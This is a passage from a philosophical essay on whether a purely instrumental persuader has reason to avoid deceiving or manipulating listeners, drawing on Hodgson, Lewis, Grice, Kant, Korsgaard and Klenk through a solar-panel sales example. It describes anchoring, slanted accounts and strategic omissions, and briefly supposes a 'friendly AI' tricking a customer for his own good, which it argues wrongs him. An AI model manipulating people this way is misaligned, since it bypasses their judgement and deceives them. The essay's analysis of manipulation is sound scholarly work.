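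A numerical example suggests when the limit makes sense. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and the evidence favours it with a Bayes factor of 2, which justifies 67% confidence. An eloquent opponent has shifted the reader's odds against the claim by a factor of 3 without adding any evidence. If the informer presents the evidence plainly, the reader ends up at odds of 2 to 3, or 40% confidence. If the informer's eloquence also shifts the odds by a factor of 3, but towards the claim, it cancels out the opponent's and the reader ends up at 67%. If it shifts them by a factor of 9, the reader ends up at 86%, which is more confident than the evidence justifies.

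So the limit isn't arbitrary for an author who wants readers to believe what the evidence supports, which is the kind of author Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic was thinking of an agent who only wants readers to accept the claim. For that agent the limit is arbitrary, since a factor of 9 works better than a factor of 3. Yudkowsky's rule is still hard to follow, because equally elegant prose may not affect readers equally. An informer has to estimate how far the opponent has misled the reader, and will be tempted to overestimate it.

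Another reply in the same discussion defended a narrower use of bias. Some biases stop people from considering an idea at all, and using a second bias to get them to consider it needn't weaken their judgement of it afterwards. In the demonstration example, Bob could still reject a bad plan if the trick only got him to sit down and listen, but not if it also got him to sign.

### Informing a patient who misjudges the risk

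A well-meaning expert may face a listener whose bias leads her to misuse accurate information. *Inform and Persuade* (Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh, 2026) models an expert who wants only what is best for the listener and chooses how informative a test to give her. The listener may overlook something that matters to her decision or update her beliefs incorrectly. In the model, some information can leave her worse off than none, but full disclosure is still the expert's best policy.

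The paper's January version, *Inform and persuade* (2026), gives a medical example. Some malaria parasites lie dormant in the liver and cause relapses. A course of drugs clears them but can rapidly break down red blood cells in patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. The clinician can order a fairly accurate test for the deficiency that needs only a basic laboratory, or a much more accurate one that needs better equipment.

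In this invented example, a successful cure is worth 10 to the patient, a bad reaction is worth −90, and refusing the drugs is worth 0. She should take them only if her chance of having the deficiency is below 10%. But she counts only a third of the harm, so she will take them if the chance is below 25%. In her region, 30% of patients have the deficiency. The weaker test detects 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

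| What the patient learns | What she does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses the drugs | 0 |
| Result of the weaker test | Takes the drugs if the result is clear | −1.8 |
| Result of a perfect test | Takes the drugs if they are safe | 7 |

A clear result on the weaker test lowers her chance of having the deficiency from 30% to 12.5%. That is low enough to persuade her, even though the remaining risk is high enough that she would be better off unpersuaded. This couldn't happen to a rational patient because, as Pan and colleagues explain, someone who reasons correctly can't lose by receiving information. She can always ignore it and choose as she would have without it.

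If a perfect test shows whether a drug will harm the patient, her bias no longer matters. Even if she counts only a third of the harm, she refuses drugs that she knows will harm her. She makes the right choice in every case, and no message can improve on that, so a well-meaning expert who can give her this test gains nothing by tricking her.

This depends on Bißbort and colleagues' assumptions that the patient can verify the advice, that she chooses between one safe and one risky option, and that her bias is moderate and monotone (roughly, more evidence of danger never makes her less worried). A severe bias can survive full disclosure. The judge who moves only a quarter of the way to the correct posterior stops at 47.5% even when she sees proof of guilt, so she acquits. Azrieli and Das state more generally that if no evidence can bring a listener's belief to a point at which she would choose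 correctly, one round of evidence can't secure the right choice. Under the same updating rule, seeing the proof again would move the judge to 61%, and she would convict. Repeating the proof adds no evidence, so it exploits her conservatism, but it brings her closer to the belief that the evidence supports.

The expert must also be able to find out the truth, and a clinic that has only the weaker test can't disclose fully. In the example, it could protect the patient by withholding the test or frightening her into refusing the drugs, but explaining the harm until she gave it its full weight would protect her just as well. An over-anxious patient is a harder case. Suppose a clear result leaves her with a 5% chance of the deficiency, but she refuses any risk above 3% and no explanation changes her mind. Taking the drugs would be worth 5 to her on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90), and a soothing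 choice of words might get her to do it. The clinician then has a reason to exploit a bias, but that reason depends on the clinician's own estimates of the danger and of how much the patient would mind a bad reaction, either of which could be wrong.

### Nudges and good intentions

The best-known defence of using people's biases for their own good comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made nudges popular. They argue that a form has to have some default, so its designer can't avoid influencing people and may as well steer them towards what they themselves would judge to be better. They also require that people can easily opt out.

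The opt-out matters because it leaves listeners some power to stop a bad plan. Suppose that, with a default, 95% of people agree to a good plan and 60% to a bad one, since many notice the harm and opt out. With gains of 10 and losses of 30 as before, the default beats a fair presentation when the persuader is at least about 71% confident that the plan is good, compared with 87% for an ordinary trick. If people don't notice the default or can't easily undo it, the share who agree to a bad plan rises towards 95% and the default loses its advantage over the trick.

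*Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) studies a principal who relies on an agent with somewhat different aims, a difference the paper calls "bias". It suggests that a designer who can't nudge as freely may provide more information instead. A rule against exploiting cognitive biases could therefore make a well-meaning persuader more informative as well as less manipulative.

But good intentions can excuse much more than defaults. *Great Product. Lousy Marketing*, a LessWrong post, argued that people who care about truth should stop refusing to use the dark arts on its behalf. It compared refusing to asking the police to give up their weapons in the hope of a peaceful world. One person replied that this attitude requires a strong presumption of one's own superiority, and asked whether the author might be overconfident. A persuader with this attitude also gives up the chance to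 learn from the other person.

A commenter on the post described someone who is sure that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, could never work. He uses the dark arts to talk people out of arrangements they have already made. If cryonics does work, he has in effect killed them, though he expected to do only good. An enthusiast who uses the same methods to sign people up means just as well. If equal numbers of sceptics and enthusiasts are each 95% sure, only half of them are right. An outsider who knew nothing else would give either persuader a 50% chance of being right, which at Suzy's stakes is too low for even a fair proposal to be worthwhile.

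The post's author answered that the particular means and ends matter, as does how carefully the persuader has reasoned about the end. This is reasonable, but the persuader is usually the one who decides whether the reasoning was careful enough. Another commenter objected to calling the dark arts "sometimes" legitimate, because people use that word to rationalise what they already want to do. He expected better reasoners to develop subtler weaknesses and disagree over higher stakes, so they would always find another occasion to use them. Someone else thought that reasoning better mostly means having fewer biases, which would leave less to exploit. The comparison with the police is also weak because when an officer fires a gun, there is usually a victim or witness who can demand an explanation, while a listener who never notices the trick can't ask for one.

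## Whether words would still inform if everyone used them only to steer

Suzy can mislead Bob about a roof survey because most people he has known report such things truthfully. If everybody chose their words only for the effects they wanted, he might have no reason to listen. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that this would happen even among perfectly rational people who wanted only the best for one another.

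### Hodgson's circle

Hodgson's target was *act-utilitarianism*, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would have better consequences. He imagined a society in which everyone applies this principle without error and knows that everyone else does too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* breaks his argument into eleven steps, which come down to these:

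1. Telling the truth does good mainly because listeners expect it and act on it.
2. So a speaker in this society has a reason to tell the truth only if she thinks her listener expects the truth.
3. The listener knows how she decides, so he expects the truth only if he thinks she has a reason to tell it.
4. By step 2, she has that reason only if she thinks he expects the truth, which brings them both back to where they started.
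5. Neither has any ground for the first expectation, so the society loses the benefits of sharing information. The same reasoning deprives it of promises.

*Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (Piper, 1978) reduces the circle to two conditionals: if telling the truth has the greater utility, people expect it, and if people expect it, it has the greater utility. Both conditionals hold in a society where people expect the truth and get it, but they also hold in one where nobody expects it or gets it.

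Even if Hodgson was right, act-utilitarianism could still be true. As the handout points out, he would have shown only that people who lived by it would get bad results. Likewise, a proof that purely instrumental agents can't inform one another wouldn't show that any of them had reasoned badly.

Hodgson's circle doesn't depend on the speakers being benevolent. Piper described the principle of utility as a special case of a general principle of efficient means, with everyone's welfare as the end. Suzy has a different end, but like a utilitarian, she doesn't value truth for its own sake, so Bob can expect the truth from her only when it serves her end.

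Suzy's situation is worse than the utilitarians' in one respect: she can face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by choosing a certain option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither chose it. Suppose she and another seller swap tips about which shopkeepers can afford panels. An honest tip is worth 3 to the seller who receives it and costs the giver 1 in lost trade, while a false tip is worth nothing and costs nothing. Each seller does better by giving a false tip, so each gets 0, when each would have gotten 2 if both had been honest.

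Donald Regan showed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that this can't happen among agents who are all maximising the same thing. If people in any pattern of behaviour switch, one at a time, to the option that is best whatever the others do, no switch can lower the total they all care about, so the final pattern can't be worse than the first. Hodgson's utilitarians could fail only by not coordinating. Purely instrumental agents with different goals could understand each other perfectly and still have reason to lie.

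### Two buttons and two codes

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that the utilitarians could reason only from the premises in his description of them. They could also know other things, such as how people in their society have used words before.

In Lewis's example, two act-utilitarians are in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. They get the best result only if both press the same colour. Suppose one of them has already pressed a button, with either colour equally likely, and can send the other one word, "red" or "green". The table gives their chance of pressing the same colour.

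| What the speaker does | Listener presses the colour named | Listener presses the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Names the colour she pressed | 100% | 0% |
| Names the other colour | 0% | 100% |

Two of these combinations work perfectly, and neither person could do better by changing alone. Lewis had called such a combination a *signalling system* in *Convention* (1969). In one of the two systems "red" means red, and in the other it means green.

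A third outcome is also stable. If the listener thinks the word is as likely to be false as true, he may as well ignore it, and if he ignores it, the speaker may as well say anything. They then match half the time, as in the society Hodgson described. His circle is real, but rationality and goodwill don't lead people into this outcome, the worst of the three, because they don't determine which one people reach.

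The third outcome is also fragile. If the speaker thinks there is a 51% chance that the listener will press the colour she names, telling the truth gives them a 51% chance of matching and lying gives them 49%, so she should tell the truth. If he can work that out, he should believe her, and they will match every time. A single earlier success might be enough to start this, and a shared language certainly would be.

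Hayward argues in *Doing Our "Best"?* that altruists who each follow their own reasons often do worse than altruists who follow "team-reasons", reasons about what they should all do together. Two people reasoning as a team would reject the outcome in which they match only half the time. But the two signalling systems would still be equally good, so these two people would also need a precedent to choose between them.

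Now suppose the speaker wants the colours to differ, while the listener still wants them to match. If she tells the truth and he believes her, she does better to start lying. He then does better to press the colour she didn't name, after which she does better to tell the truth again. Every combination in the table gives one of them a reason to change, and the only stable outcome is one in which the word carries no information. In most dealings, the two sides' interests only partly conflict, as when Bob could believe Suzy's "small" or "large" but not an exact figure.

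### Where the first expectation comes from

Peter Singer tried to show in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972) that the utilitarians could escape the circle without a precedent. One of his arguments was that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. Suppose Bob asks which of ten buses goes to the station, and he is equally likely to believe the answer or to reject it and choose at random among the other nine. The true answer gets him to the station 50% of the time. A false one gets him there only if he rejects it and then picks the right bus, a probability of 1/2 × 1/9, or about 6%.

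As the handout notes, this advantage disappears if the question has only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays. A more basic problem is that Singer's figures already assume that hearing "number seven" makes Bob more likely to take the number seven. A listener with no expectations about what people say would ignore the answer rather than believe it half the time. He would pick one of the ten buses at random and reach the station 10% of the time, whatever the speaker told him.

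Singer also argued that perfect utilitarians would hardly ever have a reason to lie, and that each truth they told would help maintain a valuable practice. But even a perfect utilitarian might enjoy being told that a hat suits him. Piper added that benevolence gives people many reasons to deceive others for their own good.

Hodgson himself replies to the argument that people would tell the truth to protect a valuable practice. He argues that people who made a habit of telling the truth, even when a lie would do more good, would have partly given up act-utilitarianism. If they kept to the principle, each would notice that a single lie does the practice very little damage.

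Another reply came from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, whose 1971 dissertation considered two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis. Each will go to the courts only if he thinks the other is likely enough to be there. If they know that people in their society have kept such agreements before, they have reason to expect it again. If nobody has yet, Gibbard thought the first few people could keep their agreements to teach others what to expect.

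Piper replied that all three assume the expectations in dispute. Hodgson thought that neither a history of kept agreements nor a known habit of telling the truth when it does good could ever begin. She also denied that the players face a simple choice between the courts and home. If their words create no expectations, either of them might just as well walk the dog or do a headstand. A promise kept by luck wouldn't help, because observers would learn only that the act was useful, not that promising had made it so. In her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper doubted that such people could communicate at all, since even a lie requires shared expectations about what words mean.

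Piper is right that Lewis and Gibbard don't derive a precedent from utilitarian reasoning. No reasoning could provide one in the button case, where the two codes are equally good. But Lewis didn't need to derive one to answer Hodgson's claim that act-utilitarians would lose the benefits of communication, because they can keep those benefits if they have any shared past.

Luck can also do more than Piper allowed. *Learning to Signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studies players who don't reason about each other but become more likely to repeat whatever has worked. In a game with two equally likely states and two messages, like the one with the buttons, such players are certain to settle on a perfect code in the long run. They avoid Hodgson's circle because they never ask what the other player expects. A rational agent who watched them would then have a precedent to reason from.

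In *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973), J. L. Mackie used simple games to argue that members of a utilitarian society could cooperate and come close to telling the truth. He expected promises to play only a limited role there, because their normal function is to help people with different purposes compromise.

Regan thought that most of Hodgson's critics had solved only the easiest of his problems, since people with a common goal are already willing to coordinate. Act-utilitarians have a harder time convincing distrustful outsiders that they can be trusted. In Piper's example, an act-utilitarian confides in a close friend who isn't one. When he advises the friend to do something, the friend can't be sure that he wants it done, because he may have calculated that this advice is the best way to get the friend to do something else. They share a code, but understanding the words doesn't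 tell the friend what the act-utilitarian wants. Bob would be in the same position if he learned that Suzy was a purely instrumental agent.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that a utilitarian in an ordinary community might do best to keep some of his exceptions to its rules secret. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept comparatively secret. Regan disagreed that utilitarians need to hide their views to influence what others expect. He argued that even a dictator whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian could make credible threats of punishment, because each punishment affects what potential offenders expect next. He claimed only that this is possible.

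### Signals as manipulation

Biologists have had a similar dispute about animals, which communicate without reasoning about expectations. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation*, argued that natural selection favours a signal if the response benefits the signaller, whether or not the signal is informative. For example, an anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like a worm and eats the smaller fish that approach it.

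Krebs and Dawkins also explained how a signal could begin. A dog that is about to bite draws back its lips. Other dogs that notice this can flee in time, so evolution favours those that do. Once enough dogs flee at the sight of bared teeth, a dog can drive others away by baring its teeth even when it does not intend to bite. The first expectation comes from a movement that no dog made to communicate, and Hodgson's utilitarians lacked this kind of starting point.

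Receivers then evolve to resist false signals, and signallers evolve to overcome that resistance. Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to become loud and repetitive, like advertising, where interests conflict. Where both sides benefit, they expected signals to be quiet and take little effort to produce, since a receiver who wants the message needs no persuading. This suggests that the same selfish process can produce both honest and manipulative signals, depending on whose interests they serve.

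*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues, replies to the more pessimistic reading. It argues that listeners would have stopped paying attention if they regularly lost by it, so communication that has lasted must on the whole benefit them. Mercier later used the same argument in his own book.

Their argument limits how much exploitation there can be but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a small fish gains 1 by eating a worm and loses 500 by dying. It should still approach wormlike things as long as fewer than one in 501 is a lure, so a rare anglerfish can keep exploiting the habit indefinitely. Dawkins called this the *rare-enemy effect*. For people the stakes are usually lower, so the share of false claims can be larger. If Bob gains 1 by acting on a true claim and loses 2 by acting on a false one, he should keep believing claims he can't check even if nearly a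 third of them are false.

### Meaning something and giving one's word

Some philosophers have looked for the limit in what it is to say something rather than in what listeners will tolerate. In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice proposed that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in her audience by means of their recognising that intention. He contrasted this with a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner. The man doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief in this sense, because his plan doesn't require the detective to recognise his intention. If he told the detective that the owner was guilty, he would be relying on the detective to recognise that he wanted to be believed.

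Grice defined meaning partly by the effect a speaker wants, so a purely instrumental agent can mean things as fully as anyone else. It can also lie, because a liar intends the listener to believe her because he recognises that she wants him to. When Suzy mentions the $90,000 warehouse, she means that the warehouse paid that much. She also wants her own price to look small, but this effect doesn't depend on Bob recognising that she wants it, and it would probably be weaker if he did. It therefore isn't part of what she means, and in this respect the anchor resembles the handkerchief. Grice's account distinguishes the two effects but doesn't give her a reason to avoid the second.

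His later lecture *Logic and Conversation* (1975) comes closer to identifying a limit on speakers who use words only to steer. Grice observed that people usually mean more than they say, and that listeners work out the rest by assuming the speaker is cooperative. A cooperative speaker says what she believes and gives as much relevant information as the conversation requires. When Suzy describes two shops whose trade grew, Bob infers that her other customers did about as well, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the eighteen whose trade didn't change. Her slanted account depends on Bob assuming that she is cooperative, which he wouldn't do if he knew that she cooperates only when it suits her. She also can't rationally intend him to believe her if she is certain that he won't. So on Grice's account, the main limit on a purely instrumental speaker is what her listener thinks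 of her.

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), thought that accounts of this sort leave out something about telling. Evidence normally becomes less convincing when one learns that somebody planted it. If Bob finds muddy footprints on his roof, he may conclude that a surveyor has been up there, but not if he discovers that Suzy made them to give him that impression. Yet when Suzy tells him something, she also does so deliberately and in order to be believed, and people don't usually hold that against a speaker. Moran explained this by saying that telling someone something is more than providing evidence. The speaker gives an *assurance*, taking responsibility for the truth of what she says and entitling the listener to hold her to it.

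Suzy can give an assurance whatever her motives. When she tells Bob that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years, she becomes answerable for the claim, just as someone who makes an insincere promise has still promised. But she can't treat that responsibility as a reason in itself. It matters to her only because a false assurance could have consequences she wants to avoid, such as a refund or an angry customer. If Bob knows this, he can rely on her assurance only as far as he expects those consequences to deter her from misleading him, so he is again weighing evidence about her incentives.

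An objection in Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) would make this matter less. Suppose Bob's accountant overhears the conversation. Suzy gave the accountant no assurance, but if she is reliable, he seems to have as good a reason to believe her as Bob does. If she is unreliable, her assurance doesn't make Bob's belief any better founded. On Lackey's view, a purely instrumental speaker whose interests kept her reliable could inform people as well as an honest one. A defender of Moran can reply that only Bob has the right to complain if the claim is false. That seems correct, but his complaint can change what Suzy says only if she cares about it.

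Holding speakers responsible for what they tell people also does not stop them from exploiting biases. Suzy assures Bob that the warehouse paid $90,000, but she never assures him that its price is a sensible comparison for his, so he has no false claim to hold her to.

### Habermas on language and understanding

Jürgen Habermas made the most ambitious claim of this kind in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), that reaching understanding is the original use of language and that using it merely as an instrument is parasitic on this. He distinguished *communicative action*, in which people try to reach agreement through claims that the others can accept or reject for reasons, from *strategic action*, in which they try to influence one another to get what they want.

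His argument started from J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something and what she causes *by* saying it. When Suzy tells Bob that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years, she makes an assertion, and by making it she may get his signature. If the assertion is a lie, she must hide her aim, and she gets the signature only if Bob believes they are having an honest conversation.

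Critics, including the philosopher Allen Wood and the literary theorist Jonathan Culler, both writing in 1985, denied that Habermas had shown that this use of language comes first. One difficulty is that "reaching understanding" can mean understanding someone's words or coming to agree with them. Suzy needs Bob to understand her, but it doesn't follow that language exists for reaching agreement. Another is that people can use language strategically without hiding their aim. A robber who says "hand over the money or I'll shoot" doesn't pretend to seek agreement, and he gets the money because the victim understands what he wants. Habermas later revised his treatment of commands and threats.

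The two-button game weakens his claim further. Its players choose words only for their effects, and their words still come to mean something. Words can therefore get their meaning from people who only want to influence each other, as long as enough of those people share goals. A lie depends on a supply of truthful statements, but the motives of the people who make those statements may not matter.

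Many exploitable biases work even without the listener's trust. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The number influenced their estimates even though no one had made a claim about Africa for them to believe. If customers stopped believing everything sellers told them, lies and slanted accounts would stop working, but a high first number and a pre-ticked box might work as well as before.

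### From everyone to a single speaker

Hodgson, Sperber and Habermas each support the conclusion that not everyone can deceive all the time. To turn this into a reason for Suzy not to deceive, one could add a principle like Immanuel Kant's, that a person should act only in ways that everyone could adopt. Kant's example was a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man relies on others not doing as he does. A purely instrumental agent can accept this argument and still borrow the money, because it has no goal of acting as everyone could, and others will go on keeping their promises whether or not it keeps its own.

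The agent might still have a reason to be fair if its own tricks damaged the trust it relies on. Regan's argument about people who take a short cut across a lawn suggests that a single lie can do such damage, though people often say it makes no difference. If a thousand crossings ruin the grass, at least one crossing must make a difference, because the total damage is the sum of the differences made along the way.

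Suppose there are 10,000 sellers of equal size, and each additional trick reduces customers' trust enough to cost the sellers 30 in total. The trick earns Suzy 15, and her share of the damage is 0.003. An act-utilitarian in her place would count all 30, plus Bob's loss, and so would refuse. Suzy has no reason to refuse unless Bob or his neighbours would hold the trick against her in particular. The argument that trust would collapse therefore gives the agents Hodgson was writing about a much stronger reason for honesty than it gives an agent with a private goal.

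The speaker's market share matters too. A seller with 60% of the trade would bear 18 of the 30, so it would do better not to use the trick, even if no customer ever traced the trick back to it. That reason applies only to tricks that reduce people's trust. An anchor that customers never notice wouldn't reduce trust, so the seller could keep mentioning the warehouse.

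## Whether respect for the listener gives a purely instrumental agent a reason

If Suzy mentions the warehouse and Bob never realises that it changed his idea of a fair price, she loses neither his business nor anyone's trust. Many people would still say that she wronged him, even if he is happy with his panels. She should have given him reasons and let him judge for himself instead of biasing his judgement.

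### What Bob can't agree to

Kant's argument about false promises depends on whether everyone could act in the same way. It may not show that Suzy acts wrongly, because a high first number might still work if every seller used one. Korsgaard (1986) found a similar gap in *The Right to Lie*. She imagined a murderer who hides his purpose and asks at the door whether his victim is at home. Everyone could lie to such murderers and the lies would still work, because each murderer would think that nobody knew his purpose.

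Kant's second formula, which Korsgaard considers stricter, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to choose one's ends by reasoning. He said the victim of a false promise "cannot possibly assent" to being treated that way.

Korsgaard takes this literally. Suppose someone asks to borrow money, falsely promising to repay it next week, and the lender hands it over knowing the promise is a lie. Because he knows, he hasn't accepted the promise but has made a gift or only pretended to accept it. A lender can't agree to be deceived, because once he knows enough to agree, he is no longer deceived. So the objection to deceiving him doesn't depend on whether he would mind. A lender who believes the promise can't share the borrower's purpose either, since he thinks he is helping with a one-week loan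 and the borrower means to keep the money.

This suggests a test on which an action uses someone merely as a means if it could no longer be the same action once that person knew about it and could stop it. Suzy's claim that the panels will pay for themselves in eight years fails the test, because it can't deceive Bob if he knows it is false. The warehouse price is less clear, because it could shift Bob's judgement even if Suzy warned him that she was about to mention a large number to make hers look small. He would know what she was doing and could leave, so he could agree to it.

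But Korsgaard also states a broader principle, that any attempt to control someone's reactions except by appealing to their reason treats them as a mere means. This includes leaving out a detail, tidying up an anecdote, or stressing one point to get the reaction you want. The warehouse price violates this principle with or without a warning, and so does the story of the two thriving shops. *Lying, Deception and Kant* argues that Kant must also condemn other deliberate deception, such as planting false physical evidence, because, like lying, it uses the other person as an automaton. Suzy therefore can't defend herself by saying that everything she said was true.

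Korsgaard describes a deceiver as working out which levers to pull to get the desired result from someone's reason. Bob appears in the expected utility formula in much the same way, as the part of the world that turns messages into signatures.

Good intentions don't excuse deception either. On Korsgaard's reading, people with poor judgement still have the right to decide for themselves, and anyone who needs their help must give them the facts and ask. A friendly AI that tricked Bob for his own good would wrong him. However, Korsgaard treats this as a standard for an ideal world. She defends lying to the murderer, because he is trying to use your honesty as a tool and you don't have to submit to that. Suzy can't use this exception, because Bob's tendency to anchor isn't an attack on her.

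### Managing someone instead of reasoning with them

The philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a related contrast in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We usually treat other people as participants in a relationship, resenting their slights and feeling grateful for their kindness. We can also take what he called the *objective attitude* and see a person as something to manage, cure or train. According to Strawson, you can fight or even negotiate with someone you see wholly in this way, but you can at most pretend to reason with them.

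Strawson thought that everyone sometimes takes the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for instance to escape the strains of involvement, but can't keep it up for long. A purely instrumental agent would presumably always take it. On Strawson's view, Suzy is still managing a wary customer when she gives him a balanced account because nothing else works on him, even though it sounds like reasoning.

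One participant in the 2010 discussion put the objection more bluntly: "If you're considering the dark arts, it's purely out of contempt." The participant argued that persistent disagreement shows each side's contempt for the other's rationality, and argued that people who can resolve a disagreement don't need tricks. This makes some sense, because people who respected each other's reasoning would treat each other's opinions as evidence, and their views would tend to move closer together.

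A persuader can exploit someone's biases without feeling contempt for him. Suzy may admire Bob's judgement, know that she would fall for the same anchor herself, and use it because she has another appointment at four. A purely instrumental agent has even less need of contempt, because it needs only an accurate estimate of which messages work on Bob, and that estimate can be flattering. It is more plausible to object, as Kant does, that exploiting Bob's biases treats him with contempt whatever the persuader feels about him. He can reason, and the persuader handles him as though he couldn't.

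### What manipulation is

The word "manipulation" usually implies this kind of disapproval, but philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

If bypassing reason means leaving it out entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything counts as manipulation, because even nagging, exaggeration and guilt trips give the listener something to think about. On a more promising version, manipulation is *hidden* influence, which fits an anchor that Bob doesn't notice. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In one example, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she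 goes there, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also points out that if a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the hidden-influence view implies that the salesman wasn't manipulating anyone. But whether the salesman was manipulating the buyer shouldn't depend on how alert the buyer was.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks govern them. Suzy thinks a warehouse's bill is irrelevant to what Bob should pay, but she tries to make it influence him anyway, so she is manipulating him. If she sincerely thought the comparison was informative, she wouldn't be manipulating him, even if she was wrong.

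Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, replies that many manipulators don't aim to make people reason badly. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where children will reach for it wants them to eat it, and any faulty reasoning is a side effect. This objection is weaker against Suzy's anchor. She too wants only the signature, but her means of getting it is to distort Bob's idea of a fair price.

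On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants to influence someone and picks a method without caring whether it reveals to that person the reasons they have. The manipulator typically thinks, "I would have used this method even if it hadn't shown you your reasons." Klenk compares this indifference to the indifference to truth that defines bullshit for Frankfurt.

| Account | Unnoticed anchor | Open guilt trip | Sound argument, used only because it sells |
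|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Noggle | Manipulation, if the speaker thinks the number is irrelevant | Manipulation only if the speaker thinks the guilt is unwarranted | Not manipulation |
| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation, if the speaker used it only because it works | Manipulation, if the speaker would have used anything that sold |

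Suzy might argue that she has to mention some number first and phrase her price in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push someone competing with him for a job off the train just before the doors close.

### A salesman with a sound argument

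The last column of the table matters most for a purely instrumental agent, which will argue soundly whenever sound arguments work best. Suppose electricity prices have risen so much that the panels would now pay for themselves at Bob's shop in nine years. Suzy shows him the full, correct calculation, and he signs. She chose it only because Bob responds to arithmetic, and she will tell the next customer about the warehouse instead.

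In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin argues that one can manipulate people using only good reasons. He quotes Claudia Mills's remark that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that a good reason may also work as well as a bad one, so a manipulator will use good reasons when they work better.

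In one of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving sensible advice, making true claims and criticising liars, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for popular policies so that she can win and enact emissions rules most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks the friend and the voters were manipulated, even though they reasoned well from good evidence.

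Both persuaders, however, hide a plan that their listeners would badly want to know about, and that may be why the cases seem manipulative. Bob, by contrast, knows that Suzy wants to sell him panels, so her case is a cleaner test of whether a persuader's attitude to reasons is enough on its own to make persuasion manipulative.

On Klenk's account, whether a persuader manipulates depends on how they chose their method, so wanting the commission isn't enough. He says a marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the aims of everyone who reads it, and still not manipulate anyone. Suppose Suzy's colleague Tom wants his commission just as much but sells only by showing customers what reasons they have to buy. He would have given Bob the same calculation in the same words, but Klenk's account implies that only Suzy manipulates.

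This relies heavily on a difference that Bob never encounters, and it seems odd to say that he was manipulated into accepting a correct calculation. Klenk can partly avoid this problem, because his account covers acting manipulatively and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. Suzy could have acted manipulatively without Bob being manipulated.

The difference would also matter to Bob on another day. Suppose the calculation persuades 60% of customers like him and the warehouse price persuades 55%. Both sellers use the calculation. If Bob is tired one evening and the calculation's chance of persuading him falls to 50%, Suzy will switch to the warehouse price, while Tom will keep using the calculation.

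Whether a purely instrumental agent could ever avoid manipulating depends on which of Klenk's formulations is used. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator is someone who never pursues revealing reasons as a final end. The agent fits this description, so it would be manipulating Bob even when it told him only facts. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice of method. An agent with a firm policy of showing customers their reasons might satisfy this condition, even if it had adopted the policy for the sake of results.

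Neither formulation implies that the agent does wrong. Klenk uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents steer young children who can't yet follow the reasons. In his view, manipulation is wrong where the norms of a situation call for persuasion.

### When good reasons wrong the listener

Avoiding tricks may not be enough to respect someone. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argued that giving people good reasons in order to help them can be disrespectful if it comes from distrust of their ability to find or weigh those reasons and intrudes before they have had a chance to think. Suppose Bob wants to spend the weekend going over the figures. Suzy is sure he will get them wrong, so she sends him a page of excellent arguments on Friday night. Everything on the page is true, but she has taken away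 his chance to work out the decision for himself.

Persuaders can also mislead people into believing what the persuaders themselves think is true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls one way of doing this *rational manipulation*. Suppose Suzy sincerely and reasonably believes that panels are right for Bob. She knows about a shop fire caused by a different make of panel and expects him to give it far too much weight, so she doesn't mention it. If Bob has no compelling reason to expect such an omission, she has rationally manipulated him. Breakey argues that this disrespects Bob's autonomy, because he would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant and hasn't agreed to let her select it. It also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only while Bob doesn't know about it.

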